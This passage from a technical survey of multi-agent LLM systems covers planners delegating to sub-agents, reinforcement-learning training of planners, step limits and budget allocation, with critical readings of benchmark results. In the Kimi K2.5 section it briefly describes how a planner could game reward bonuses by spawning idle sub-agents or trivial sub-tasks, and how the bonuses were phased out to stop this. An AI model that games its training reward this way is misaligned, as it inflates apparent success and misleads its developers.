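For the sixth shop's quote, the planner might ask for the July day rate for an electric bike. The context could be the shop's web address and the dates used for the other prices. The only tool would be a browser, and a cheap model might be good enough. AOrchestra's planner has only two tools, one to delegate and one to finish, so it cannot do any of the work itself. After each sub-agent stops, another model reviews the record of its work and summarises the main points.

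The researchers varied the context given to sub-agents on 50 GAIA questions, keeping the sub-agents' model, tools and standing instructions the same. Sub-agents that received a selection of earlier findings scored 96%, those that received only an instruction scored 86%, and those that received the planner's entire context scored 84%. However, the scores for each difficulty level imply totals of 92%, 84% and 84%, in the same order. Selected context scored highest on both sets of totals, but its lead on the second set is only four questions.

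*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on its model, describes a planner that creates each sub-agent from a name and a set of standing instructions, without choosing its model. The planner uses a separate tool to assign tasks to sub-agents by name, so it can use the same one again. In one demonstration, a user asked for a web page about 24 hours of video-game recordings, stored in 32 video files. The planner created a sub-agent for each video file, and each sub-agent saved its analysis to a separate file. The planner read these analyses and created nine more sub-agents to extract short clips.

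In *AOrchestra*'s main comparison, the planner always uses Gemini 3 Flash, so the model is constant across systems only in the runs where the sub-agents and rival agents use it too. In those runs, AOrchestra scored 52.86% on 70 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 34.29% for the best rival, a simple programming agent named mini-SWE-agent. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it scored 82%, against 64% for a plain ReAct agent. When its sub-agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, however, AOrchestra scored 76% on SWE-bench Verified, below the 84% that mini-SWE-agent scored with DeepSeek alone.

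Some of the rival systems may not have been set up well. Claude Code scored 25% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Haiku 4.5, while a plain ReAct loop with the same model scored 63%.

Another test in the same paper better isolates the planner's effect. The researchers ran two existing agents on Terminal-Bench, first alone and then as sub-agents under AOrchestra's planner, using Gemini 3 Flash throughout. The ReAct agent's score rose from 28.57% to 48.57%, and mini-SWE-agent's rose from 34.29% to 44.29%. However, the planner could delegate up to ten times, so it could try again after a failure. In the main comparison, with three separate attempts per task and no planner, ReAct solved 47.14% of the tasks at least once and mini-SWE-agent solved 50.00%. Repeated attempts could therefore explain most of the gain, although three attempts help only if the user can tell which one succeeded.

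On GAIA, AOrchestra answered 80.00% of questions correctly, while the ReAct agent answered 66.06% correctly at least once in three attempts. But AOrchestra cost $0.79 per question, enough to pay for about eleven ReAct attempts at $0.07 each.

### Training a planner to delegate

Developers can also train a model to delegate instead of relying on its prompt. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a training program scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When sub-agents do some of the work, it is hard to tell whether the plan or the sub-agents' work was responsible for the score. For example, a good plan can fail because a sub-agent misread a page. The systems below deal with this by training only the planner.

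*Agent-as-Tool* (Zhang, 2025) is an early and very small example of training a planner. The planner was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and its sub-agent was GPT-4o-mini with a web search tool. Zhang trained the planner on 180 questions, with twelve attempts at each. The reward depended on how closely the answer matched the correct one, with a penalty for answers in the wrong format. Training ignored the text of the sub-agent's reports, so the planner wasn't rewarded or penalized for words it hadn't written.

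In one example, the untrained planner passed on the whole question almost unchanged. The trained planner split it into two steps and asked for each separately. Across four sets of questions, the average share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 38.4% before training to 40.9% after, with the same models.

### Kimi K2.5's agent swarm

Moonshot used the same principle on a much larger scale. It froze the sub-agents as copies of earlier versions of the model and updated only the planner. To save computation, it began with smaller sub-agents and moved to larger ones later. *Kimi K2.5* gives the reward for an attempt as

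reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf measures how well the system did the task, and the other two terms are bonuses.

The r_parallel bonus rewards the planner for starting sub-agents. Without it, the planner can learn to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. An untrained planner may delegate badly, so at first it may score lower with sub-agents than alone. It would then stop delegating before it had learned to delegate well.

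A planner could collect this bonus by starting many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the r_finish bonus rewards sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete. A planner could still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial sub-tasks. Moonshot therefore gradually reduced the bonuses' weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so that only the quality of the result counted by the end of training. Kimi's launch post describes this as encouraging parallel work early on and shifting the focus to success later.

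Moonshot also chose training tasks that encouraged the planner to work in parallel, though the prompts didn't tell it to. Many tasks required searching a large number of sources or following several lines of reasoning, and a single agent would struggle to finish them within its limits. The limits applied to critical steps, which count parallel work only by its slowest branch, so extra sub-agents helped only if they shortened the job. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both increased during training.

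The technical report compares the swarm with a single agent running on the same model:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts from the web) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's internal swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Much of the swarm's lead on BrowseComp comes from how the harness handled a full context. The single agent scored 60.6% when running out of context counted as failing the task, and 74.9% when the harness instead discarded the history and let it continue. This change cuts the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. The harness did not do this for the single agent on WideSearch, where it might also have raised the score. Moonshot designed the internal benchmark to include very large jobs that suit parallel work, so a big gain there is less surprising.

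The gain in speed is clearer. On WideSearch, Moonshot reports a speed-up of about 3 times at lower target scores, rising to 4.5 times at the highest.

These comparisons hold the model constant, but they don't show how much the training helped. Measuring that would require testing the planner before and after training with the same delegation tools. Moonshot has kept the method for its next model, Kimi K2.6, whose planner can direct up to 300 sub-agents, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*.

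### Rewarding single decisions

Moonshot's reward scores a whole attempt, which may contain dozens of decisions. In *E3-ORCH*, the training program scores each milestone and each graph separately. It returns to one decision in an attempt, has the planner make that decision again, and runs the rest of the task from there. Everything before the decision is the same in both versions, so a difference in results is more likely to come from the decision. The sub-agents may also behave differently in each run, which can change the results, so the program repeats this several times and builds a tree of alternatives.

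Each decision receives three rewards. One is for cost, and is positive if the decision led to cheaper work than the alternatives made at the same point. Another is 1 if the output is well formed and the harness can run it, and 0 otherwise. A graph that contains a loop or assigns work to an agent that doesn't exist gets 0.

The third reward is for success, and it takes account of how many runs support it. For a decision followed by *n* runs, of which *k* succeeded, it is the estimated probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision that failed in all *n* runs:

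R = 1 − B(*k* + 1, 2*n* − *k* + 2) / B(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1)

where B is the beta function. One success in one run gives 0.83, two in four gives 0.92, and four in four gives 0.996. With no successes, the reward is 0.5 however many runs there were. A plain average would rank one success in one run far above two in four, even though a single run is weak evidence. When Liu and colleagues used the plain average instead, scores fell by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

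Scoring single decisions also helped. When the researchers replaced the tree with independent attempts, the average score on two research benchmarks, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, fell from 14.2% to 10.0%. Removing the cost reward lowered scores by only 0.7 to 1.7 points, but the sub-agents wrote 24% to 82% more tokens, weighted by price.

In the comparison with other trained planners, all the systems used the same sub-agent models and tools, and every competing system with a planner used the same planner model (Qwen2.5-7B) and training settings as E3-ORCH. E3-ORCH scored highest on all seven benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. On GAIA, it scored 20.5% with Qwen2.5-7B sub-agents, against 17.2% for the next best system. With GPT-5-mini sub-agents, which the planner had not worked with in training, it scored 45.7% against 43.1%.

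A single ReAct agent on GPT-5-mini scored 29.1% on GAIA. The gap to E3-ORCH is much wider here, but it reflects both training and delegation, because E3-ORCH's planner had trained on about 7,000 tasks and the ReAct agent had no extra training. Liu and colleagues also report that their system achieved 1.16 to 1.59 times as much per token as the best rival, but they count only the tokens that sub-agents write, leaving out the planner's output and everything the agents read.

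### Learning from examples

A planner can also learn by imitation, which needs no reward. *AOrchestra* trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,000 recorded examples of Gemini 3 Flash delegating work. Training the planner raised the system's GAIA score from 56.97% to 68.48%, with the sub-agents running on Gemini 3 Flash both before and after. The cost per question also rose, from $0.36 to $0.68, because the trained planner made 56% more attempts. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts rather than from better briefs or a better division of the work.

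The researchers also improved a planner without changing its model. They let the planner choose among several models for its sub-agents, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite its prompt after reading records of its work, with the scores and costs. After five rounds, accuracy on GAIA rose from 72.12% to 75.15%, and the cost per question fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The version that used Gemini 3 Flash for every sub-agent was still more accurate, at 80.00%, but it cost more, at $0.79 per question.

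## How are step limits set, and what happens when one is reached?

A stuck agent may never write the final message that ends its loop, so harnesses limit each run, usually to a number of steps. In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents, this setting is called max_turns, and OpenAI uses "turn" to mean a step. The default is ten turns, according to Tessl, which documents software packages.

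Other harnesses calculate a limit for each task. *MAX TURNS* describes one, Bernstein, that does so unless the developer supplies a number. Bernstein starts agents through adapters, some of which can't accept the developer's number. In that case the harness logs a warning and uses its own figure, so a developer who doesn't read the log may rely on a cap that isn't in force.

### What a limit can count

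A step limit only loosely controls how much an agent does. According to the documentation for TanStack's JavaScript library, *maxIterations* counts model turns, and one turn can contain many parallel tool calls. Developers who want to cap tool calls have to add a separate check.

Under the same step limit, models can make very different numbers of tool calls. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, gave six models a ten-step limit on 423 problems, each of which required a program and a machine-checked proof that it was correct. A full ten-step run with GPT-5.4 contained about 21 tool calls, because the model often ran three searches at once, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made one call per step. At list prices, the whole set cost $65.06 with GPT-5.4 and $2.23 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but GPT-5.4 solved about four times as many problems.

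Harnesses can count other things, and each count leaves a gap:

| Limit on | What it controls | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Model calls by one agent | A step can include many tool calls or a very long context |
| Tool calls | Searches, clicks and file changes | One call can start a sub-agent that runs for hundreds of steps |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | A paid search or a slow website uses very few tokens |
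| Money | The bill | A model on the developer's own computer has no price per call, so it can loop for free |
| Time | How long the user waits | Parallel sub-agents can spend a lot in a few minutes |
| Depth of delegation | Sub-agents that start their own sub-agents | An agent can still start any number of them at a permitted level |
| Agents running at once | Peak load | The planner can start one batch after another |

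Delegation depth and the number of sub-agents each agent can start need separate limits because their effects multiply. If every agent can start four others and the harness allows three levels below the planner, one request can lead to 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 sub-agents.

Developers often combine several limits. The Orchestral framework that Roman and Roman describe caps the number of steps, records the price of every model call and offers a limit on cost. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a timeout that developers can set for a tool. A step limit can't stop a tool that hangs, because the step never ends and the step count doesn't increase.

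A limit can also cut off useful work. In Yao's ten-step tests, 1.8% of runs crashed because the model used up its output allowance for a single call, which also had to cover its reasoning. About three-quarters of these crashes involved Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The limits in AgentOrchestra

Zhang and colleagues give each agent in AgentOrchestra its own step limit. The last column below shows the most work each could do if called once at each of the planner's 50 steps.

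| Agent | Limit | What the limit counts | Maximum over 50 planner steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 50 | Steps | 50 |
| Researcher | 3 | Rounds of research | 150 |
| Analyser | 3 | Rounds of analysis | 150 |
| Tool generator | 10 | Steps | 500 |
| Browser agent | 5 | Steps | 250 |
| Computer-use model | 50 | Actions on the screen | 2,500 |

The researcher is limited to 3 rounds of research and the computer-use model to 50 actions on the screen, so the two limits can't be compared directly. A round, from writing the queries to judging the results, takes several model calls. An action may be a single click or scroll, so filling in a short form can take a dozen.

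The analyser's rounds vary even more, because in each one it goes through all the files it has received. Three rounds might take a handful of model calls for a photograph and dozens for a long PDF. Unless the analyser finds the answer early, the number of calls depends more on the length of the files than on the limit.

Zhang and colleagues explain the limits in general terms, as a balance between depth, efficiency and resource use. Their ablation varied which agents were present but not how long each could run, so it does not show whether three rounds are too few or 50 planner steps too many.

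### How nested limits multiply

A sub-agent's count restarts each time the planner calls it, so a planner with 50 steps can use 150 rounds of research even though each call to the researcher allows at most three. The planner should keep its last step for ending the run, which lowers the figures in the table by 2%. However, the form it fills in at each step has room for more than one tool call, and calling several sub-agents in one step would raise those figures.

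The maximum for browsing is probably higher than 2,500. The paper's appendix describes a browser run of "typically 50 steps" as one stage of the browser agent's work. The 2025 version explicitly allows the browser agent five steps and applies the limit of 50 to each call the agent makes to its browser tool. If the revised system works the same way, one assignment to the browser agent can involve 5 × 50 = 250 actions, and a full run of the planner can involve 50 × 250 = 12,500.

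A small change to the planner's limit can therefore have a large effect on the number of screen actions allowed. Zhang and colleagues raised the planner's limit from 20 steps in the 2025 version to 50 in the revised one. Under the nested reading, this raised the maximum number of screen actions from 5,000 to 12,500.

Ordinary runs stay far below these figures. Complex tasks in AgentOrchestra used about 100,000 tokens, which would be only 40 tokens per action in a run of 2,500 actions. The maximum matters when something goes wrong, for example when a website keeps returning an error and the planner keeps sending the browser agent back to it.

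### One pool for all the agents

Yao's planner and sub-agents share a limit of 50 model calls, however the planner divides the work. Similarly, when an agent in OpenAI's SDK hands off to another, the loop continues with the new agent under the existing limit.

When sub-agents share a pool of calls, each one leaves fewer for the others. In Yao's first design, each sub-agent could take up to five steps. If the planner starts four sub-agents, that round can use 21 calls, including the planner's own, so two such rounds can leave only eight. Without the five-step cap, the first sub-agent could use up the whole pool and leave the planner unable to respond to its findings.

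Some systems divide a pool of steps according to what each sub-task needs. Yao tried a simple version that set the number of steps per sub-agent based on how many sub-agents were running. On small batches of problems, the results stayed within the normal variation between runs.

### Critical steps

A count of all steps is a reasonable guide to cost, but a poor guide to waiting time when sub-agents run in parallel. Critical steps are the steps on the longest chain that must run in sequence. If the planner delegates in rounds and waits for each round to finish, then

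critical steps = sum over all rounds of (planner's steps + steps of the longest-running sub-agent)

Suppose a planner takes 4 steps and starts three sub-agents at once, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The total is 4 + 10 + 12 + 30 = 56 steps, but only 4 + 30 = 34 are critical. If the same sub-agents ran one after another, all 56 would be critical.

Adding sub-agents would shorten this run only if they split the longest job. If two sub-agents could each do 15 steps of the 30-step job, the number of critical steps would fall from 34 to 19 and the total would stay at 56. An extra sub-agent repeating the 30-step job would leave the critical count at 34 and raise the total to 86.

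A limit on critical steps, such as the one Moonshot set when it trained Kimi K2.5, does not by itself prevent that wasteful extra sub-agent, so a developer who also cares about cost needs to limit total steps, tokens or money. Critical steps also only approximate time, since a step that waits for a slow web page takes longer than one that reads a short file.

### What the planner gets back

If the browser agent in the bicycle shop example reaches its step limit on the sixth shop's booking form, one page before the price, the planner could receive anything from an error to a useful account of the form, depending on the harness.

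When an agent reaches its step limit, OpenAI's SDK raises a MaxTurnsExceeded error by default. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes losing both the final output and the last tool result, even though the agent seemed to have finished some of the work. The user caught the error and tried one more round of tool calls, but got the same error. A planner in this position would receive the error but no indication that the browser agent had almost reached the price.

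Developers can replace the error with a prepared answer. The example in OpenAI's documentation returns a message saying that the agent couldn't finish within the limit and asking for a narrower request. The planner can at least act on this message, but the wording is the same whatever the agent had done, so the planner might narrow a request that was already narrow enough.

Orchestral returns the model's last message when the loop reaches its limit. If the model was still calling tools, that message might be "Next I'll enter the dates", and a planner that doesn't check it could treat it as a report. AgentOrchestra's browser agent has a related weakness. After a run, it returns a summary of the content it extracted if there is one, otherwise a final result, and otherwise the output of the last action. Zhang and colleagues added these fallbacks because the output format varies. If a run stopped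 halfway through a form, the last fallback might return only the result of a click.

The researcher and analyser in AgentOrchestra handle the limit better because they still write a report, with sources, from everything they have collected when they run out of rounds. In the bicycle shop example, this report could say that the form asks for dates and a frame size before it shows a price, and that the agent had completed both pages. The harness has to leave room for the report, either by reserving a model call or, as in Anthropic's Research feature, by telling the agent to stop and write up its findings before it reaches the hard limit.

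Forcing a final answer to the user, as AgentOrchestra does at the planner's last step, is riskier. A guess can't lower the score on a benchmark that counts only correct answers, but it might lead the bicycle shop's owner to change a price. A forced answer should therefore state which parts are missing.

Pausing the run keeps all the work. In a separate guide, also titled *Running agents*, OpenAI distinguishes failures, such as reaching the turn limit, from expected pauses, such as waiting for a person to approve an action. After a pause, the run should continue from the same state. OpenAI warns against treating an approval as a new turn, partly because this would make the turn count inconsistent. Yao's later designs extend the idea to step limits by letting the planner reopen a sub-agent with its full context and more steps. A browser agent that ran out of steps one page short of the price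 could then finish in a step or two, as long as the form was still open.

### Limits that are too small

A sub-agent with a tight limit can use up most of its steps before it starts on the actual task. In Yao's study, agents wrote programs and proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They had one tool that searched Lean's mathematical library for useful theorems and another that submitted an attempt and returned any errors. In the first planner-based design, the planner suggested a different approach to each sub-agent and gave it up to five steps.

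With GPT-5.4, sub-agents in the first round averaged 4.2 steps, 11.2 searches and just under one submission. When GPT-5.4 worked alone, it never searched and submitted in the same step. If the sub-agents behaved the same way, they spent about three of their four steps searching. A single agent made about 3.5 submissions in ten steps, so it had several chances to correct a proof after reading the errors. Most sub-agents had little chance to do this. They also started without the results of earlier searches, so they often repeated those searches.

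Short step limits are inefficient because each new sub-agent uses some of its steps to orient itself. In a simplified example, if this takes three steps, a five-step limit leaves two for the task and a ten-step limit leaves seven. Ignoring the planner's own calls, a pool of 50 steps would allow ten five-step sub-agents with 20 useful steps in total, or five ten-step sub-agents with 35, while a single agent would have 47.

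Yao's results follow the same order. Every design in this table had 50 model calls per problem:

| Design | Solved with GPT-5.4 | Solved with GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 95.0% | 57.0% |
| Five-step sub-agents | 67.8% | 49.6% |
| Five-step sub-agents that the planner can resume | 66.4% | 47.0% |
| Ten-step sub-agents that the planner can resume | 81.8% | 49.9% |
| The same, with new sub-agents able to inherit earlier contexts | 88.2% | 54.8% |

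Five steps were enough for many of the easier problems. The first sub-agent alone solved 41.8% of the full set with GPT-5.4. But the limit can't explain the whole gap between the first two rows, because letting the planner resume its sub-agents didn't help. GPT-5.4's resumed sub-agents averaged 8.5 steps in total but only 1.5 submissions. Yao suggests the planner's new advice may have been responsible, since it mentioned theorems that other sub-agents had found, and the resumed sub-agents looked them up.

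The move to ten steps came with other changes. The planner started sub-agents one at a time and could read the full record of each one's work instead of only a short summary. These changes may account for some of the 14-point gain with GPT-5.4.

In the ten-step design, context seems to have mattered as well as the limit. After a first sub-agent failed, the planner could either resume it or start a new one with an empty context. With GPT-5.4, the new sub-agents averaged 15.1 searches and 1.9 submissions and solved 17.9% of their problems, while the resumed ones averaged 2.3 searches and 2.7 submissions and solved 38.7%. This comparison is biased in favour of resuming, because the planner was more likely to resume a sub-agent that was close to a proof. But when Yao let new sub-agents start from an earlier context, they also searched much less for each submission, and the overall score rose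 to 88.2%.

The right limit also depends on the model and the problem. Using GPT-5.4, Yao's single agent solved 60.3% of all the problems within ten calls, so the SDK's default limit would have missed more than a third of the problems it eventually solved. On the 62 hardest problems, it had solved 20 after 20 calls, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50. A limit of 20 would have prevented 34 of those solutions. Yao thinks the agent may have started slowly because it was stuck on its first strategy until it tried another.

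A step limit stops slow runs that would eventually succeed as well as runs that never would, although some harnesses also look for signs of stalled work. With GPT-5.4-mini, raising the limit from 10 to 50 steps on the same 62 problems increased the number solved from 8 to 11 and the average number of tokens per problem from 40,000 to 207,000.

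## Can a fixed budget be divided among agents according to need?

Fixed limits don't account for how hard a sub-task turns out to be. In the bicycle shop example, the researcher might finish with steps to spare while the browser agent runs out. Anthropic's Research feature uses rules of thumb to match the number of tool calls to the difficulty of the question. A planner with a fixed total could instead try to calculate where each step would help most.

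### The allocation rule

Suppose agent *i* produces work of quality fᵢ(xᵢ) when it spends xᵢ, and the total budget is B. The problem is to

maximise f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ B

If each extra token given to an agent adds less than the one before, the best division is the one in which the last token given to each agent adds the same amount. As long as a token would add more for the browser agent than for the researcher, moving it to the browser agent raises the total. The exception is that an agent gets no tokens if its first would add less than the other agents' last ones.

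For example, two agents share ten steps. With *b* steps, one produces work of quality 1 − exp(−b/2) and the other 1 − exp(−b/6), so the second is three times slower to approach its best. An extra step adds about ½·exp(−b/2) for the quick agent and ⅙·exp(−b/6) for the slow one. Setting these equal gives

½ · exp(−b₁/2) = ⅙ · exp(−(10 − b₁)/6)

so b₁ = 1.5 × (ln 3 + 10/6), or about 4.1 steps, which leaves 5.9 for the slow agent. The total quality is 1.497, compared with 1.483 for five steps each. All this calculation improves the result by about 1%.

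The gain is small because the best split happens to be close to an even one. Other budgets and weights move it further away:

| Steps to share | Weight of the slow agent's work | Best split (quick, slow) | Gain over an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Same as the quick agent's | 4.1, 5.9 | 0.9% |
| 30 | Same | 9.1, 20.9 | 2.2% |
| 3 | Same | 2.4, 0.6 | 6.0% |
| 10 | Three times as much | 2.5, 7.5 | 9.2% |

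With only three steps, the slow agent could achieve so little that most of the budget should go to the quick one. Allocation therefore matters most when the budget is small or when one agent's work is much more important than another's.

The rule can divide steps badly when returns don't diminish from the start. A sub-agent that spends its first steps searching, as Yao's did, should get either enough steps to finish something or none.

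### ZEBRA

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, applied the rule to agents that work in a fixed order. In their main tests, the agents write a program in four phases: they plan it, break the plan into parts, write the code, and then review and revise it. Before the run, a model estimates three numbers for each phase:

- the tokens needed for acceptable work, at about 50% of the phase's potential quality
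- the tokens needed for near-best work, at about 90%
- how critical the phase is to this task, from 0 to 1.

A separate program, not the model, divides the budget. It turns the model's estimates for each phase into a curve, a(1 − exp(−bx)), where *x* is the money spent, *a* is the phase's criticality and *b* sets how quickly the curve approaches its maximum. The two token estimates for a phase each imply a value of *b*, so the program takes the geometric mean of these values and converts it from tokens to dollars. It then searches for the gain per dollar at which the phases' shares add up to the budget.

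One programming puzzle had a budget of 1.8 cents. The last column below shows what happened when the researchers asked the same model to divide the money itself.

| Phase | Tokens for acceptable work | Tokens for near-best work | Criticality | ZEBRA's share | Model's own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 300 | 600 | 0.8 | 6% | 11% |
| Break into parts | 400 | 800 | 0.7 | 8% | 11% |
| Write the code | 800 | 1,500 | 0.9 | 14% | 33% |
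| Review and revise | 600 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 72% | 44% |

Revision gets most of the money despite its low criticality because it runs on GPT-4o, which costs about 17 times as much per token as the GPT-4o mini used in the other phases. When the model divides the budget itself, its estimates imply that an extra dollar would add over a hundred times more in revision than in planning. With too little money, the revision broke off partway through a function, and the system fell back on the unrevised code. ZEBRA's program passed more than half the tests in 6 of 15 runs, compared with 3 of 15 under the model's own division. The researchers picked this puzzle because ZEBRA did well on it, so the averages are better evidence than this example.

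Those averages come from 150 programming problems with 15 runs each. One version of ZEBRA adds the quality scores of the phases, and the other multiplies them on the assumption that a failure in one phase spoils the rest. The table gives each method's score as a percentage of the score without a budget.

| Budget as a share of the usual cost | Model divides the money | ZEBRA, adding | ZEBRA, multiplying |
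|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.1% | 92.0% | 94.4% |
| 80% | 94.3% | 98.1% | 97.5% |

At the 50% budget, the multiplying version spent almost exactly as much as the model's own division, so the comparison is fair. At 80%, the two versions of ZEBRA spent 19% and 37% more than the model's division, because the model had assigned money to phases that couldn't use it. The gains came from medium and hard problems, while the methods tied on easy ones at both budgets.

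An equal split scored 5 to 6 points below the multiplying version of ZEBRA. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also tried a much simpler method, dividing the budget in proportion to what each phase usually uses, with 71% for revision. This tied with the adding version and scored only about one point below the multiplying one. Much of ZEBRA's advantage may therefore come from giving revision enough of the budget to finish. A developer with records of earlier runs could do that without any estimates, whereas ZEBRA needs no records.

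On HotpotQA, with question answering divided into three phases, ZEBRA kept 92.4% of the score achieved without a budget, compared with 82.9% when the model divided the budget itself. ZEBRA gave the phases 31%, 39% and 30% of the budget on average, and an equal split did just as well.

The estimates also cost money, equal to about a third of the budget at the 50% level, and the main results exclude this cost. On the programming problems, ZEBRA still beat an equal split that had 80% of the usual cost to spend, so the estimates were worth the expense. On HotpotQA at 50%, ZEBRA's advantage over the model's own division of the budget was no longer statistically significant once the estimates were paid for from the same budget.

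A planner that creates sub-tasks as it goes has no fixed list of phases to estimate. It could apply ZEBRA's method to one batch of briefs at a time, but nobody has shown that this helps. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen re-estimated the last two phases partway through a run and redivided the leftover money, scores didn't improve, possibly because two phases leave too little to rearrange.

### Choosing agents under a cost ceiling

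A system can also stay within a ceiling by using cheaper models or fewer agents. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes both choices before the work starts. It selects the models with an integer programme, a calculation that picks whole numbers of items under a limit. The programme's weights favour one stronger model over any number of weaker ones that the budget could buy, but it must pick at least two models. A small trained policy then arranges them in one of four structures: a line, a star of parallel workers, a loop of work and criticism, or a planner directing the others. The policy's reward depends on success, with a bonus for money saved and a penalty for exceeding the budget.

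The researchers used two models, DeepSeek-V3 and the cheaper GPT-4.1 nano. The table compares BAMAS at its most accurate with systems that used only DeepSeek-V3. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MBPP contains short Python tasks.

| System | GSM8K accuracy | Cost per 1,000 problems | MBPP accuracy | Cost per 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 95.4% | $1.43 | 80.8% | $2.66 |
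| MetaGPT, with fixed roles and workflow | 93.5% | $3.24 | 82.2% | $3.74 |
| Two agents in a line | 95.1% | $0.62 | 80.8% | $1.04 |
| BAMAS | 95.3% | $0.54 | 82.6% | $0.53 |

Yang and colleagues highlight that BAMAS cost 86% less than MetaGPT on MBPP and 62% less than AutoGen on GSM8K. Against a harder comparison, two agents working in sequence, it saved only 12% on GSM8K but still halved the cost on MBPP. The tables don't include a single agent, which might have been cheaper still. BAMAS never went over budget on GSM8K, and did so on at most 3% of problems in a harder maths set.

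The policy never chose the planner. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its cost and to the damage a bad plan can do. But a planner has little to delegate in a short maths problem, so the finding is weak evidence about research that takes hours.

BAMAS has to estimate costs in advance. *MeterRouter* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds agents one at a time and subtracts what each one actually cost before choosing the next. It rules out models it can no longer afford and uses the remaining money to set a hard cap on the length of the next call. Across five benchmarks, it was about as accurate as the strongest multi-agent system and cost 82% less than the strongest multi-agent router.

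### Can agents predict what they will need?

A planner can't reliably divide a budget by simply asking each sub-agent for an estimate. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that programming agents consistently underestimated their token use when asked to predict it before starting.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested predictions during the work as well. They recorded five models doing tasks without being told of a budget, then replayed each run up to every step and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that needed searches, software repairs from SWE-bench and a simulated warehouse. On SWE-bench, the results were:

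| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted ranges that contained the true figure | F1 score for spotting failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 32.8% |

The ranges cover only runs that succeeded. Missed failures and false alarms both lower the F1 score. GPT-5.2 Instant gave the best ranges but was the worst at spotting failure, so a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the other. The best result for ranges across all four kinds of task was 50.2%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro on the warehouse task.

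Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated on every kind of task. In runs that failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget.

Even so, the warnings were useful. Stopping a run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. On the box puzzles, training raised a small model's accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%, but the estimated ranges from this model, Qwen2.5-7B, contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

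Forecasts of token use based on past runs can be more reliable than an agent's own. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trained a small statistical model on records of earlier runs. The 90% ranges it gave before a task began contained the true total 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the agents' own ranges. Its single best guess before the task was no better than the best rival method's, but its error was 28% lower once the run was under way. In a replay of recorded runs, those with budgets based on its forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than those with a fixed budget, and the same share finished.

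All these predictions come from single agents working on their own tasks. A planner has a harder job because it must estimate another agent's work, often before that work begins. But it needs only a reasonable division, which is possible even with bad estimates. If both agents in the ten-step example needed twice as many steps as expected, the best split would change from 4.1 and 5.9 to 5.8 and 4.2, but the original split would still deliver 97% of the best possible quality. Similarly, random errors of about 50% in ZEBRA's curves lowered its score by only 1.4 points. However, errors of that size eliminated its advantage over the model's own division when they tended to go in the same direction in every phase.

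Forecasts improve during a run, so a planner could start each sub-agent with a small budget and decide later which ones should get more. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a system that allows this. When a sub-agent runs out of budget, it pauses with its history intact and returns control to the planner, which can revise the brief and resume the sub-agent, start another one or end the work.

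### Telling agents what they have left

An agent needs information about its budget to plan how to use it. The Budget Tracker in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), which needs no training, adds a short notice to a single agent's context at every step, showing how many calls to each tool the agent has used and how many remain.

In *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), a planner and its sub-agents share one pool of model calls. The planner gets a notice each time the system uses another tenth of the pool. At 90%, it gets a final instruction, headed "FINISH NOW", to submit its best answer on that step, with a warning that the system will otherwise submit the most recent sub-agent's work, which may not be the best.

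A planner can be told its budget and still use it poorly. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and observed behaviour, a GPT-5.5 planner that chose each action in a single call used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls. Its score stayed near 64% whether it had 400 calls or 1,200. Every system in the study received budget notices, so the results don't show how much the notices help.

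Dahal and colleagues also built a planner that works in four stages. It assesses the results so far, proposes options, weighs them against the remaining budget and then writes the briefs. The proposing stage isn't given the budget, so that it won't rule out ideas that need many calls too early. With GPT-5.5, this planner's score rose from 64.1% with 400 calls to 71.5% with 1,200. But the extra stages use calls too. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, it scored 56.6%, against 62.7% for the simpler planner, and it scored higher than the simpler planner only with a larger budget.

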